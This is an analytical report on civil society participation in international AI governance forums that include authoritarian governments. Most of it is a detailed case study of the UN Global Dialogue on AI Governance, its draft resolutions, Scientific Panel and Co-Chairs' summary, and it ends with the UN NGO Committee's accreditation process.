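# Civil society participation in international AI governance forums that include authoritarian governments

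## What participation means and how to tell whether it matters

Governments now discuss how to control artificial intelligence in many international forums, including United Nations meetings, talks on autonomous weapons, summits hosted by a different country each time, and conferences convened by China. Most of these forums include authoritarian governments. Most also claim to be open to civil society, meaning organisations independent of both government and business, such as human rights groups, trade unions, community groups and public-interest research bodies. What forums allow these organisations to do ranges from listening to, in rare cases, voting. It is harder to tell whether their participation changes what governments do.

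In an "intergovernmental" process, only states negotiate and decide. A "multistakeholder" process gives governments, companies, civil society and technical experts a recognised role, though not necessarily an equal one. An outsider can learn little from the multistakeholder label alone. *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), a student research report from the Geneva Graduate Institute, found no agreement among scholars on who holds a "stake" or who may speak for it. It also notes that states still largely decide whether a process will be multistakeholder, so civil society's access usually depends on the governments it is trying to persuade.

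Forums define civil society differently. In 2005, a UN working group on internet governance named three main stakeholders (governments, the private sector and civil society), with no separate category for university researchers. The UN's new AI Dialogue lists academia and the technical community separately, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for organisations that want to take part. Two forums that each report "200 civil society participants" may therefore have counted different kinds of people.

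Government-organised NGOs are registered as non-governmental, but a state created, funds or directs them. State funding alone is weak evidence that a group is one of these, since many independent groups take government grants. Whether the group ever contradicts its government is better evidence.

A forum's list of refusals leaves out organisations that never applied because they had lost their registration or their travel budget. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates political systems using the judgments of several thousand country experts. Its latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), found that repression of civil society organisations had worsened substantially in 39 countries over ten years, and that governments in 37 had tightened control over which organisations may form and operate. The United States is among the countries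 where repression increased. The US government also ended over 90% of the contracts of its aid agency, USAID, in early 2025, which left many US-based organisations short of money.

### Which governments count as authoritarian

An authoritarian government is one that does not face free and fair multiparty elections. V-Dem's researchers draw the line with four regime types:

- **Closed autocracy:** no multiparty elections for the executive, and basic democratic freedoms are absent.
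- **Electoral autocracy:** multiparty elections take place, but the fairness of the vote, or the freedom to speak and organise around it, falls short.
- **Electoral democracy:** elections are free and fair, and those freedoms reach a satisfactory level.
- **Liberal democracy:** in addition, courts and the legislature constrain the executive, and the law protects civil liberties and equal treatment.

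This report counts both closed and electoral autocracies as authoritarian. Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, so a forum open to every UN member will include many of each. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are closed autocracies, while Russia, Egypt, Singapore and Rwanda are electoral ones. Among the past and upcoming hosts of the AI summit series, South Korea, France and Switzerland are liberal democracies, the United Kingdom is an electoral democracy and India is an electoral autocracy. Even the Council of Europe, whose AI treaty came mainly from democracies, includes electoral autocracies such as Türkiye and Azerbaijan.

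These labels are imprecise. Expert ratings carry a margin of error, and 21 countries are close enough to the line between democracy and autocracy that they could belong on the other side. Kenya, Nigeria and Malaysia are classed as democracies but might be autocracies, while Indonesia and Mexico are classed as autocracies but might be democracies. Depending on how the doubtful cases are classified, the world has between 74 and 95 democracies. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators defend the data but call the breakpoints between regime types "arbitrary", because the underlying scores are continuous. Two countries with different labels may therefore be more alike than two with the same label.

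India is the awkward case because it has hosted an AI summit and its government rejects the classification. Nord and colleagues list it as an electoral autocracy, without the mark they give to doubtful cases. (One sentence in their text calls India an electoral *democracy* since 2017, which contradicts their own table. This is probably a slip, because the previous edition dated India's descent into electoral autocracy to that year, as The Wire (2025) reported.) Other raters place the country higher. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) rates India "Partly Free", with 62 points out of 100. The Economist Intelligence Unit called it a "flawed democracy" in its index for 2021, according to the Indian news site Article 14. But India's score on that index fell by 0.33 points in 2025, one of the larger falls that year, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy stabilizes globally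 after eight years of decline, EIU says*.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has dismissed such ratings as the work of "self-appointed custodians of the world" (Scroll, *Foreign minister rejects reports questioning democracy in India*). Open Magazine's opinion piece *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026) makes a better objection, which concerns the measure rather than who does the judging. It argues that V-Dem combines two different things, the conduct of elections and freedom of expression and organisation. India's Freedom House scores differ on a similar divide, with 31 of 40 points for political rights but only 31 of 60 for civil liberties. A rater who looks mainly at elections will tend to call India a democracy, while one who gives heavy weight to the freedom to organise and criticise may not.

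The freedom to organise is central to a question about civil society, which is a reason to keep V-Dem's label. But the label is disputed, and a finding about the New Delhi summit should hold whichever label the reader prefers.

Democracies also sit in every one of these forums, with the same procedural powers as authoritarian governments. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, note that the United States and the United Kingdom were among the governments that refused to sign the final declaration of the 2025 Paris summit. When a civil society proposal fails in a mixed forum, the presence of authoritarian governments does not prove that they blocked it, so it is necessary to find out which delegation objected.

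### From attending to voting

The table sets out five degrees of participation. The examples are invented.

| What the organisation may do | Plain example |
|---|---|
| Attend | A trade union's observer listens while delegates debate AI in hiring. |
| Speak | A disability-rights group gets three minutes at the microphone after the states have finished. |
| Submit text | A privacy group sends in a paragraph on facial recognition, and the organisers post it online. |
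| Join the drafting | A lawyer from a rights group sits with the delegates who are rewriting an article and proposes changes line by line. |
| Vote | A consumer organisation casts one of the 30 votes on whether to adopt a standard. |

Participation is consultative when governments are free to accept or reject the contribution, as they are when civil society groups attend, speak or submit text. It is decisional when the groups have a formal share in agreeing the text, such as a vote or a veto. Joining the drafting can be either. A civil society lawyer who helps draft an article is still only advising the delegates if they can finalise it over her objection.

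Large numbers of contributions to public consultations are easy to produce but hard to interpret. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro report that two consultations run by a coalition of research institutes before the Paris summit drew more than 11,000 contributions from citizens around the world. That figure measures how many people submitted something, but no rule obliged governments to use any of it.

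The table describes access, so a higher position in it is not evidence of greater effect. Ki and colleagues make a similar criticism of the "ladder of participation", a long-standing model in this field. The model covers only the extent and level of involvement, and so misses influence that organisations gain by other routes, such as public campaigning that puts a subject on the agenda. Their evidence is thin (six interviews, all about two European processes), but the point is sound without it. A group that never attends a forum may still brief a delegation that has a vote there. Groups with access may also struggle to have influence. The interviewees had formal channels into both European processes but often found it difficult to get a hearing.

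### Four ways in

An organisation usually gets into an international forum by one of four routes, and a different actor controls each.

The oldest form of participation is consultative status, a standing accreditation from the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). Governments control who receives it, since a committee of 19 member states examines each application and the Council makes the final decision. Accredited organisations have access to UN premises and to many meetings without having to ask again each time. Government-organised NGOs can also apply.

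Under a non-objection rule, the organisers circulate a list of applicants for a particular process, and each organisation is admitted unless a state objects. In the strictest form, a single objection is enough, so any government can exclude a group that most states would have welcomed, and only groups acceptable to the least tolerant government present get in. The rule's effect depends a good deal on whether the objecting state has to identify itself, whether it must give reasons, and whether the other states can overrule it.

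Open registration lets in anyone who meets published conditions and signs up in time, but the organisers set the conditions, the deadline and the number of seats. The AI Dialogue uses open registration for each session, and Global Partners Digital warns organisations not to assume that taking part once guarantees a place the next time. The guide rates the Dialogue "partly open", meaning that there are medium-sized barriers to meaningful participation.

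The last route is an invitation from the host government, which draws up the list and need not explain it. An organisation that hears nothing has no refusal to appeal against. The host can use the list to convene a lively, critical meeting or just to get a photograph with friendly NGOs, and attendance figures may be similar in both cases.

Forums often combine these routes, for example by admitting holders of consultative status automatically and applying a non-objection rule to everyone else. The host country also issues the visas, so it can influence who attends even when it has no formal role in accreditation. Some people can't afford to attend even though no government has tried to exclude them, and Ki and colleagues list financial and logistical constraints among the common obstacles.

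### What the forum produces and how it decides

Global Partners Digital sorts digital-policy processes into those with legally binding outcomes, those that discuss or agree on norms, and those that only hold discussions. These processes produce four kinds of document, and how much a sentence that civil society wanted matters depends on which kind it appears in.

A chair's summary is an account of the meeting written by whoever chaired it. States do not negotiate it, which reduces its political weight, as Global Partners Digital notes of the AI Dialogue's summaries. It is also the easiest document for civil society to influence, because only the chair needs convincing. States bargain over the wording of a negotiated text, such as a UN resolution, so governments that might have preferred to remove a phrase have at least accepted it if it survives. Later negotiators can then cite the phrase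 to those governments. A voluntary declaration commits the governments that sign it politically but not legally, and a reluctant government can decline to sign, as happened in Paris. A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, so their lawyers examine every clause, and a late suggestion from an NGO meets the most resistance.

The documents that civil society can most easily shape tend to be the ones that governments can most easily ignore, so an organisation that adds up its mentions across all four kinds will overrate its success.

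The decision rule matters as much as the document. Under majority voting, a proposal passes if enough states support it. The UN General Assembly, for instance, requires two-thirds of the members present and voting on important questions and a simple majority on the rest. Under consensus, a text passes without a vote if no state formally objects.

In a hypothetical forum of 100 states, civil society groups want a paragraph requiring governments to publish an assessment of any AI system their police use. After a year of work, they have persuaded 94 delegations. Five are indifferent and one is opposed. The paragraph would pass easily by majority vote, but if the forum decides by consensus, the one opponent can block it. More often the opponent won't need to, because the chair will anticipate the objection and remove the paragraph or soften it until it merely "encourages" publication "where appropriate".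 The final text will then barely reflect that the groups persuaded nearly every delegation.

Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro draw a parallel with France's Estates-General of 1789, where the commoners represented at least 97% of the population. But each of the three orders had one vote, so the clergy and the nobility together could outvote them two to one. The Estates-General decided by majority rather than consensus, but under either rule, public support affects decisions only as far as the rule allows.

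Consensus rules can also help civil society. An organisation that wants to stop a clause, such as one endorsing mass surveillance, needs only one government willing to object. Under majority voting, outvoted states may stay out of whatever the majority creates. If those are the states that build the most powerful AI systems, the majority may have a strong text that covers few of those systems.

### Testing for influence

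Civil society participation matters if it changes who attends, the agenda, the wording, the decision or its implementation.

Civil society participation can change who attends, the agenda, the wording of texts, the decisions states make and how they implement them, and the evidence differs for each. Attendance has changed if, for example, a delegation brought affected people to speak because an NGO asked it to, or states relaxed an accreditation rule after a campaign. Evidence of a changed agenda would be a topic that was absent from the first programme and present in the next, with a record of who pressed for it. Changes in wording are the easiest to trace, provided the successive drafts are public. A changed decision is a stronger claim than changed wording. It means that a government voted differently, or that states opened negotiations they would otherwise have put off. Implementation,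 which gets the least attention, is what happens at home afterwards, such as whether an organisation used an international commitment to make a ministry publish something it had been withholding.

The most common mistake is to treat a match between a group's request and the final text as proof of the group's influence. Suppose a rights group writes to every delegation in March, asking that a UN text require "meaningful human review" of automated welfare decisions. In July the states adopt a text containing those words, and the group announces a victory. But a draft from the previous November already had the phrase, because two governments had taken it from their own national laws. A friendly diplomat had shown the group that draft, and the group had asked for what it expected to get. Its letter did not introduce the phrase, though it may have helped to keep it in.

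The case for influence would be much stronger if the phrase were missing from the November draft but appeared in April's, the delegation that proposed it said it took the wording from the group's letter, and nobody else had been asking for it. A sceptic could still reply that the delegation wanted a clause of this kind anyway and used the group's wording because it was available. A claim of influence needs some reason to think the text would have been different without the group, and similar wording alone does not provide one.

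Testimony is useful but needs to be treated with care, because NGOs and governments both have a motive to call a consultation a success. NGOs want to impress their funders, and governments want to show that they listened. A delegate's statement that an NGO changed her government's position despite its initial reluctance is stronger evidence than a press release from either side.

Observers can also underestimate an organisation's influence. If it spends three years successfully keeping a bad clause out of a text, the published version will contain no sign of that work. The only evidence will be in earlier drafts or the accounts of people who were in the room.

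## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN's AI Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments discuss the civilian uses of AI with companies, civil society, academia and the technical community. It grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, states decided to start the AI Dialogue and to create a Scientific Panel to inform it. They then had to negotiate how each would work.

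The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), on 26 August 2025. The adoption was by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so no government, authoritarian or democratic, formally objected. The resolution excludes military AI.

### What changed between the drafts

Three earlier versions of the text, labelled rev2, rev3 and rev4, show how civil society's role changed as states negotiated. All four versions describe a forum "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", with a multistakeholder plenary and human rights among its subjects, but states repeatedly rewrote the plan for what should follow the first two sessions and the rules for choosing the Scientific Panel.

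| | rev2 | rev3 | rev4 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up to the first two sessions (paragraph 8) | A chapter on AI in the Compact's review | Consultations on a resolution | Negotiations on a declaration that stakeholders may endorse | Consultations on "common understandings", taking stakeholder contributions into account |
| Nominations to the Panel that deserve "due consideration" (paragraph 3) | Those of states and others | Those of states and others | None mentioned | Those of states |
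| Panel may consult outside experts (paragraph 1) | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Future of the Panel and the AI Dialogue (final paragraph) | States "shall" review both | The Assembly "may" decide on continuation | The Assembly "may" decide on continuation | The Assembly "may" decide on continuation |

Paragraph 8 changed the most. Under the UN General Assembly's rev2 draft, states would have added a chapter on AI to the Compact's review, drawing on the summaries and discussions of the first two sessions. The rev3 draft replaced the chapter with consultations on a separate resolution. Neither draft required negotiators to consider anything from civil society beyond the record of the AI Dialogue.

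Under the UN General Assembly's rev4 draft, governments would have negotiated a declaration and then left it "open to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders". The adopted text includes neither step. Instead, governments will hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" and must take into account "contributions from other stakeholders", a phrase that none of the three drafts contained.

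Whether civil society came out ahead depends on how useful endorsement would have been. NGOs, like companies, could have signed the finished declaration or stayed away, but they would have had no say over its wording. A refusal from well-known rights groups might still have embarrassed the governments, and a signature would have given a group some standing to complain when a government later ignored the text. Civil society lost both of those chances, but organisations can now send in their views before governments agree on anything, while the wording can still change. This is probably better for a group that cares more about content than recognition, although the document it might influence has been weakened from a declaration, which diplomats understand, to "common understandings", whose political weight is unclear.

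The adopted text also puts the Co-Chairs of the second AI Dialogue in charge of the negotiations. Rev4 had given that role to the diplomats running the Compact's review. Because the Co-Chairs run the multistakeholder meeting as well, they should at least have heard civil society's arguments.

On the Scientific Panel, the change went against non-governmental organisations. In the first two of these drafts, states asked the UN Secretary-General to give due consideration to nominations from governments "and other nominations". Rev4 mentioned no nominations. In the final text, states asked for due consideration only of nominations from governments, though a rights group can still encourage a good candidate to apply.

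The drafts don't identify which delegation sought each change, so they can't show whether the endorsement clause was removed at the urging of governments that distrust NGOs or of governments that simply did not want to negotiate a declaration on AI.

### Where consultation ends

Civil society groups can speak in the AI Dialogue's plenary, which is multistakeholder under paragraph 5 of the resolution, although governments also have their own high-level segment. A disability-rights group could, for example, use the plenary to argue that governments should publish an assessment of any AI system that decides welfare claims. The proposal would then depend on the session's two Co-Chairs, who choose the main topics and write the summary. Under paragraph 7, the President of the General Assembly appoints the Co-Chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

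Only the Co-Chairs need persuading at this stage, but they are ambassadors who need governments to keep attending. According to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, getting to the first session with all member states on board took "careful political deliberation", including over the design of the thematic sessions. The Co-Chairs may leave out a sentence that would make their job harder, even though they are free to write what they like.

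The earlier stages are consultative, and decisions begin under paragraph 8, when the Co-Chairs of the second session hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas". The disability-rights group has no seat in these consultations. The Co-Chairs must take its contribution into account, but the resolution sets no deadline for contributions and does not require anyone to publish them or explain why one had no effect. It also sets no voting rule for the consultations. An understanding that several governments reject is hardly "common", so a small number of opponents could probably keep the welfare proposal out of the agreed text.

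Even an agreed text would only be an input to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Under paragraph 12, the General Assembly, where only governments vote, may decide at that review whether the AI Dialogue and the Panel continue. When the first session opened, a UN press release carried by IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) stressed that developing countries took part "with full standing to shape outcomes – not as observers". That fairly describes what the resolution gives their governments, but the resolution gives nothing comparable to NGOs from the same countries.

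### Seats on the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel is the only part of this system where people from outside government have a formal say in a text. Its 40 members serve three-year terms. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call with published criteria, and the General Assembly appoints them. The first call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to a UN press release carried by EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*.

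The criteria are expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence. The resolution reserves no seats for civil society.

The Assembly's power over individual names is less clear. In rev2, states described a "closed list", which suggests the Assembly would accept or reject the Secretary-General's selection as a whole. They had removed "closed" by rev3, and the adopted text does not say whether the Assembly may replace individual names. Either way, governments have the final say over who sits on the Panel.

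Panel members serve in a personal capacity. They elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa does not represent journalists or press-freedom groups on the Panel, and no organisation can instruct or recall her. The same applies to any member who works for an NGO.

Panel members help write the Panel's yearly report. The Assembly can discuss the Panel's work with its co-chairs up to twice a year, but the resolution gives governments no right to edit the report. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe the harm a facial recognition system does but can't tell governments to ban the system. Panel members also have no vote in the AI Dialogue and no formal role in the consultations on common understandings.

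The Panel may be more useful to civil society as a source to cite, because a government can dismiss an NGO's research as advocacy more easily than the findings of a panel that the General Assembly appointed. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation, find several long-standing civil society concerns in the Panel's preliminary report, including the concentration of power in a few technology companies and AI's effects on human rights and the environment. They also complain that the Panel rarely identified the companies and governments responsible. Civil society coalitions cited the report within a month, pointing to the Panel's doubts about whether existing liability law can hold multinational companies to account.

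### The first cycle

The President of the General Assembly launched the AI Dialogue in September 2025. The first Co-Chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of whom also chairs the Global Mechanism, the UN's cyber security forum. From January 2026 they consulted online and in person, and received more than 1,500 written submissions.

Aneja and Gupta report that civil society sent the largest share of the written suggestions, and that more than half of all suggestions came from Asia and Africa. The Co-Chairs also asked what the AI Dialogue should look like and which existing initiatives it should build on, so organisations could comment on the design of the forum as well as on AI. Aneja and Gupta welcomed this but could not tell how much the Co-Chairs would use the answers.

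Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the computing power, skills or institutions to develop and regulate AI. Most of the other groups ranked safety first. The rankings in the UN's press release do not show how many civil society organisations agreed with each other. Participants asked for the process to continue after July in more than 500 submissions, roughly a third of the total.

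Some organisations wanted a permanent place for their subject. In May 2026 the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for a standing agenda item on human rights and gender equality, and for recommendations on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that governments should prohibit. Human rights became one of four thematic clusters in Geneva, but only for that session. The coalition deserves little credit for the cluster, because resolution 79/325 had already listed human rights among the AI Dialogue's subjects. According to Aneja and Gupta, the same four themes had also structured the consultations since January.

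Attending the AI Dialogue required registering for that session, but registration did not guarantee a chance to speak. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the first morning's programme, which set aside two hours for governments in the plenary and one hour for a multistakeholder segment. Delegations came from 163 countries, along with more than 1,000 other organisations. If the time had been shared equally, each delegation would have had about 44 seconds and each organisation less than four. Most delegations and organisations therefore had to listen, which made it important who chose the speakers.

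The thematic clusters offered more chances to take part. After the panel discussions, states and stakeholders could speak if they had signed up in advance, and a United Nations transcript shows that the organisers wanted these discussions to produce ideas for the Co-Chairs' summary. Non-governmental applicants could also apply to co-chair a cluster. A United Nations page asked for a minister or other high-level figure from governments and a senior representative from all other applicants. But two of the clusters ran at the same time on the first afternoon, so an organisation that could afford to send only one person had to choose between them.

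Five civil society coalitions set out their complaints on 31 July in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They thanked the Co-Chairs but said that too few women and Indigenous people were heard, and that governments and other participants had too few opportunities to talk to each other directly. They asked the UN secretariat to tell speakers explicitly when they were on the list and to make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead, probably because the lists had been unreliable. They also wanted a way for people to contribute if they could not attend or get a chance to speak.

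Visas were another obstacle. The coalitions asked the secretariat to help "critical voices" obtain them, especially people from the Global South, but didn't report how many had been refused, so it is hard to say whether Swiss visa decisions kept out a handful of people or a large part of the intended civil society presence. Travel money depends on donors, since the resolution only encourages governments, companies and foundations to pay for participants from developing countries. The resolution requires donors to make their contributions public.

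The United States stayed "outside of or peripheral to" the AI Dialogue, in Aneja and Gupta's words, though it had not blocked the resolution the year before. This hurts civil society because a group that wants stricter rules for the companies building the most advanced systems could approach 163 delegations in Geneva, but would have had little chance to lobby the government with the most direct authority over many of those companies. Aneja and Gupta add that US policy influences the positions of smaller and allied countries, so the US stance may also affect some of the delegations that did attend.

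### How many people attended

Published attendance figures differ by more than a thousand. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE, reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries.

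The larger figure most likely counts registrations and the smaller one attendance. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reported that Tammsaar was already speaking of more than 4,000 participants on 6 July, the first of the two days. He can't have had a final attendance count by then, but he would have had a registration list. The lower figure appeared in September alongside the Co-Chairs' summary. The country totals fit the same explanation, since a person can register from a country whose government sends no delegation. This is an inference, as none of these sources explains how participants were counted, and people who followed the session online could also account for part of the gap. "More than 3,000" is the safer figure for attendance.

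Neither figure shows how many people came from civil society. The total of more than 1,000 organisations includes companies, universities, technical bodies and international organisations as well as NGOs.

### Checking civil society's requests against the summary

The five coalitions wrote their read-out partly to influence the Co-Chairs' summary, which came out 39 days later, on 8 September. Comparing the two is one way to test whether civil society affected the AI Dialogue's main document.

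The comparison below uses the four "areas of emerging convergence" that the Co-Chairs identified, as published in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). This part of the summary matters most for what comes next because it records what the Co-Chairs considered common ground. It is also a demanding test, since an idea missing from the four areas may still appear elsewhere in the 18-page summary as something that participants raised. "No match" in the table means only that the Co-Chairs did not include the idea in the four areas.

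| What the coalitions asked for | Closest wording in the four areas | Result | Who had already raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, institutional and human rights capacity | "technical and institutional capacity" | Match, without human rights capacity | States, in resolution 79/325; governments ranked capacity first |
| Meaningful participation of all stakeholders, including civil society | "multistakeholder engagement" | General match | States, in resolution 79/325 |
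| Human rights due diligence and impact assessments before harm occurs | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" | Principle only | States had listed human rights as a subject |
| Attention to unequal effects by gender, age and disability | "protecting children from AI-related harms" | Match for children only | The UN Secretary-General, on the opening day |
| A statement that human rights law already applies to AI | None | No match | States had mentioned international law, but only on oversight |
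| Bans or moratoria on unacceptable uses | None | No match | Panellists in Geneva had called for red lines |
| A precautionary approach as the baseline | Opportunities "weighed against its risks" | No match | |
| Environmental harm as a core issue | A list of AI's "implications" that omits the environment | No match | States had used the same list in resolution 79/325 |

The two closest matches, capacity and stakeholder participation, are the weakest evidence that the coalitions influenced the Co-Chairs. Both were in the resolution eleven months before the coalitions wrote their read-out, and capacity was also the governments' first choice. The Co-Chairs would probably have included both even if the coalitions had written nothing.

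The resolution does not mention children, who were added to the agenda later. The coalitions had asked for attention to children's rights, particularly where schools use AI, but much more powerful people were pressing the same point. On 6 July, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a child safety pledge, and Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, urged governments and companies not to wait for a framework that all 193 members could accept. Civil society may well have helped persuade them earlier, but the read-out can't have, because it came more than three weeks after their speeches.

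The Co-Chairs' wording on human rights resembles the Global Digital Rights Coalition's, probably because both used standard UN language rather than because the Co-Chairs borrowed from the coalition. In May, the coalition wrote that all human rights must be "protected, respected and promoted throughout the full lifecycle" of AI technologies. In September, the Co-Chairs wrote of "respecting, protecting and promoting human rights" throughout the AI life cycle. The first half of the Co-Chairs' phrase was the title of the human rights cluster, according to a United Nations transcript of that session, and the UN human rights office and the World Bank had led the planning of the cluster. The Co-Chairs' version is also weaker, since it asks governments to "consider" protecting rights throughout the life cycle, while the coalition wanted them to do so.

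A match would be more convincing if the wording were unique to the coalitions. For example, they asked for "provenanced and consent-based data" about populations that existing records barely cover. Few others would have come up with that phrase independently, so finding it in the summary would be good evidence that the Co-Chairs had used the read-out. Neither that phrase nor any equally distinctive wording appears in the four areas. Unlike the resolution, the summary has no negotiated drafts to compare, so testimony from the Co-Chairs or their staff would be the best remaining evidence.

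The request for red lines is the easiest to trace through the process. The Global Digital Rights Coalition made it in May. In Geneva, panellists wanted human rights principles to become "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines", according to eTrade for all. The five coalitions repeated the request after the session and gave the Co-Chairs a list to start from, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and manipulative design. They pointed out that the General Assembly had accepted the idea of such limits in a 2024 resolution. The Co-Chairs still did not list red lines as common ground. Part of the coalitions' list may have been unattainable anyway, because it included AI systems that enable lethal force, and military uses are outside the AI Dialogue's mandate.

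The Co-Chairs may have described the areas of convergence accurately when they left out red lines. If some governments opposed red lines, the Co-Chairs could not honestly have reported agreement, and the four areas would reflect what states were prepared to accept, regardless of how many organisations had asked for more.

The treatment of safety is harder to explain this way. Most of the non-governmental groups had ranked safety first, and one cluster in Geneva was about safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Yet the words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the four areas, and risks and harms are mentioned only in passing or in connection with children. Capacity, which governments ranked first, takes up nearly all of one area and is mentioned in another. The main findings thus follow the governments' ranking more closely than that of most other groups, even though civil society sent the most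 submissions.

### Which governments spoke about human rights

Governments' statements in Geneva help to explain why the common ground was so general. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The statements of Türkiye, Japan and a group of countries promoting AI capacity-building had none either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law.

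The blog concludes that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions". The divide doesn't fall neatly between democracies and autocracies. Japan is a democracy, but its statement, like Türkiye's, did not mention human rights. The Group of 77 includes both kinds of government, and a joint statement can go only as far as its members agree. Uruguay, a member, raised human rights when it spoke for itself.

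Silence on human rights also does not amount to opposition. All these governments had accepted a resolution that makes human rights one of the AI Dialogue's subjects, and a delegation with a few minutes to speak may leave out things it supports. Still, a government that did not mention human rights in Geneva may accept a sentence about them when governments bargain in 2027, but it is unlikely to fight for one. Civil society groups need delegations that will propose and defend their wording, and on this evidence the EU, Australia and Uruguay are the obvious ones to approach first.

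Agreement looks more likely on access to AI technology. EJIL: Talk!'s contributors single this out as the recurring theme that could produce commitments, and it fits the governments' interest in capacity. Aneja and Gupta worry that treating limited access as the main problem hides who profits when AI spreads and whether it works well enough to be worth spreading. If the 2027 consultations settle on access, governments will be able to point to a real result, but critics like Aneja and Gupta will see the UN promoting a technology whose value it should have questioned.

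### Preparations for May 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to co-chair the session. Like their predecessors, they must run a discussion and describe it, but they must also get governments to agree on common understandings in time for the Compact's review in September 2027.

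The first Co-Chairs reported that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) argues that the AI Dialogue's universal membership makes this disagreement worse. Including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it difficult to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. Both effects matter to civil society organisations. Many have argued for years that poorer countries should have a say in AI governance, but including more governments also means that more of them could object to red lines.

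Civil society has already begun to organise for the second session. On 8 July, the day after the first one ended, 180 people from civil society, academia, government and the UN met in Geneva and discussed how to get human rights priorities into global processes, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*. The five coalitions want Williams and Cha to keep holding online and regional consultations, and to link the AI Dialogue to the AI summit series. They also want Williams and Cha to attend the Internet Governance Forum, a UN multistakeholder meeting about midway between the two sessions, and to draw on it when they set the agenda.

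Aneja and Gupta want formal channels for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the AI Dialogue's priorities and findings, rather than just more consultation. They also want recurring regional meetings with their own resources. They suggest separating questions that need more debate from harms that researchers have already documented, so that the UN can set firmer expectations about those harms. A formal channel would not give organisations a vote, but it would make it harder for the Co-Chairs to ignore a contribution without anyone noticing.

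The two new Co-Chairs could do some of this without asking the General Assembly. Paragraph 8 requires them to take stakeholder contributions into account but does not specify how. They could invite written comments before the intergovernmental consultations begin, publish each draft of the common understandings, and state which suggestions they put to governments. Governments could still refuse every suggestion, but organisations could see at what stage a proposal failed and perhaps which delegation objected to it, information that a Co-Chairs' summary does not provide.

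## The UN's NGO Committee and its cyber security forum

The AI Dialogue used open registration. Elsewhere at the UN, governments examine organisations one at a time, and a single government can keep one out for years. On the NGO Committee, whose 19 member states examine applications for consultative status, governments keep organisations out mainly by asking questions. In the Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum on cyber security, one government's objection is enough to exclude an organisation. States in that forum discuss how AI is changing cyber threats, and its first Chair, Egriselda López, also co-chaired the AI Dialogue.

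### How questions delay an application

An application for consultative status goes through these steps:

1. The organisation applies, and UN staff put the application before one of the Committee's two yearly sessions.
2. Any member state may ask the applicant a question. If no member does, the Committee normally recommends that ECOSOC, which has the final say, grant the status.
3. If a member does ask, the Committee puts off the application. UN staff pass the question to the organisation and relay its answer.
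4. When the answer arrives, the same state or another one can ask something else, and the Committee puts off the application again.
5. If an organisation leaves questions unanswered for more than three sessions, the Committee closes its file.

A state can ask a question without support from the other members and without having to argue that the applicant is unsuitable. The applicant receives no refusal that it could contest.

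The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited 15 years for consultative status. Dalits, the people at the bottom of South Asia's caste hierarchy, suffer most from this discrimination. India's government persistently obstructed the application, according to *The UN NGO Committee*, an analysis by CIVICUS Lens, which is part of a global alliance of civil society groups. The Committee meets twice a year, so India had roughly 30 opportunities to ask another question. The network got its status in 2022, after campaigners took the case to ECOSOC. The Council can therefore end a delay when the Committee won't, but few small organisations could keep an application going for that long.

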